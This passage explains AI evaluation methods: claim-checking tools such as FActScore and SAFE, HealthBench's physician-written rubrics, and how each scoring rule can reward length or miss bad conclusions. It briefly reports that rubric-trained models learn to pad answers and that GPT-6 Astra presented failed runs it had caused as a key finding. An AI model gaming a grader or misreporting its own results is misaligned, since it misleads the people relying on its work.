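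In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, one of the best-known claim-checking methods. It splits a biography into short statements that each contain one fact and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58 percent at the time. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, which uses a language model and Google searches to check statements. It first rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then drops statements irrelevant to the question, searches for evidence about the rest and labels each one as supported or not by the search results.

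SAFE agreed with human checkers on 72 percent of about 16,000 statements. The researchers reexamined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Checking one answer with SAFE cost about 19 cents, compared with $4 for human checkers.

The share of supported statements has the same weakness as Arena's accuracy ranking, since a model can do well by writing one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a measure of how much the answer covers. If an answer has *S* supported statements and *N* unsupported ones, and a reader wants about *K* facts, then

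$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This solves the problem of very short answers but rewards longer ones. With *K* = 64, one of the values the researchers used, an answer with 20 supported statements and no errors has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.31, for a score of 0.48. An answer with 60 supported statements and 15 unsupported ones has *P* = 0.80 and *R* = 0.94, for a score of 0.86. The second answer may well be better for someone who wants a thorough overview, but someone who wanted only the 20 most important facts would get 40 facts they didn't need and 15 doubtful statements. The score is the same for both readers. Once an answer has *K* supported facts, adding more true statements raises the score only by reducing the share of unsupported ones.

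HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large example of grading by rubric. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An example might be +8 for telling the user to call an ambulance, or −6 for recommending the wrong dose. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

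$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total points available from positive criteria}}$$

A few hundred experts can evaluate any number of models if they write the grading criteria once and a grading model applies them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' agreed with each other's. Asking the grading model many narrow questions should also reduce the bias toward longer answers that some automated judges have.

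HealthBench takes length into account. One of its seven themes tests whether the model gives the amount of detail the user needs, and physicians could deduct points for replies that were too long. But many other criteria reward an answer for including specific information. Completeness accounts for 39 percent of the criteria, while communication, which covers length among other things, accounts for 8 percent.

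Suppose a rubric has 40 points, with 10 for each of two essential pieces of advice and 5 for each of four useful extras. It deducts 5 points if the reply is too long. A short reply that gives only the essential advice scores 20/40, or 50 percent. A rambling reply that adds three of the extras scores (20 + 15 − 5)/40, or 75 percent, even though a user in an emergency might be better off with the short one. A model trained to do well on this rubric would learn to mention everything that might be on it.

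Claim checks and rubrics catch different mistakes. A claim check would catch the false statement about the cake pans even if nobody had expected a model to make it. A rubric would catch it only if one of its criteria covered pan size or the grader considered the mistake under a broader criterion. In the tax example, everything the agent wrote about the two dates could be true, so a claim check would find nothing wrong, but a rubric with a criterion for the 2027 deadline would take off points. Neither method is good at catching an answer whose statements are all true and relevant but lead to a bad conclusion, unless the expert who wrote the rubric anticipated that conclusion.

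### What is easy to check and what people need

Teachers have long faced a version of this problem. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Nearly all markers would give it the same mark, so the test is reliable, but it measures only a small part of a pupil's ability to write. An essay shows more of that ability but is harder to mark consistently. In AI evaluation, the spelling test corresponds to a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, and the essay to a GDPval report, on which experts agree 71 percent of the time.

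Many of the problems people find in AI work aren't wrong answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed 172 cases in which first-year software engineering students reported stepping in to deal with a problem in an AI system's output. In 74.4 percent of cases, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too general or too complicated. Only 16.9 percent involved an error. The course was more about design than programming, which makes unsuitable output a more likely complaint. Students could also report only the errors they noticed, and a fluent mistake is easier to miss than an obviously overcomplicated proposal.

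Developers may widen the gap between how well models do on checkable work and on other work, because they can use automatic grading for training as well as testing. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, has suggested that agents do unusually well on one programming test partly because it gives them a precise specification to check their work against, or because companies already train on similar tasks. If so, good results on tests with answer keys will overstate how well the same models do on open-ended work. This may also partly explain why correcting the French arena's rankings for style didn't bring them closer to benchmark results.

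Readers depend most on presentation when a task has no answer key and they lack the expertise to judge the work. In one of Epoch's October tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A claim checker could have confirmed that figure from the records, but only a grader who understood the experiment and asked why the runs had failed could see that the finding was worthless.
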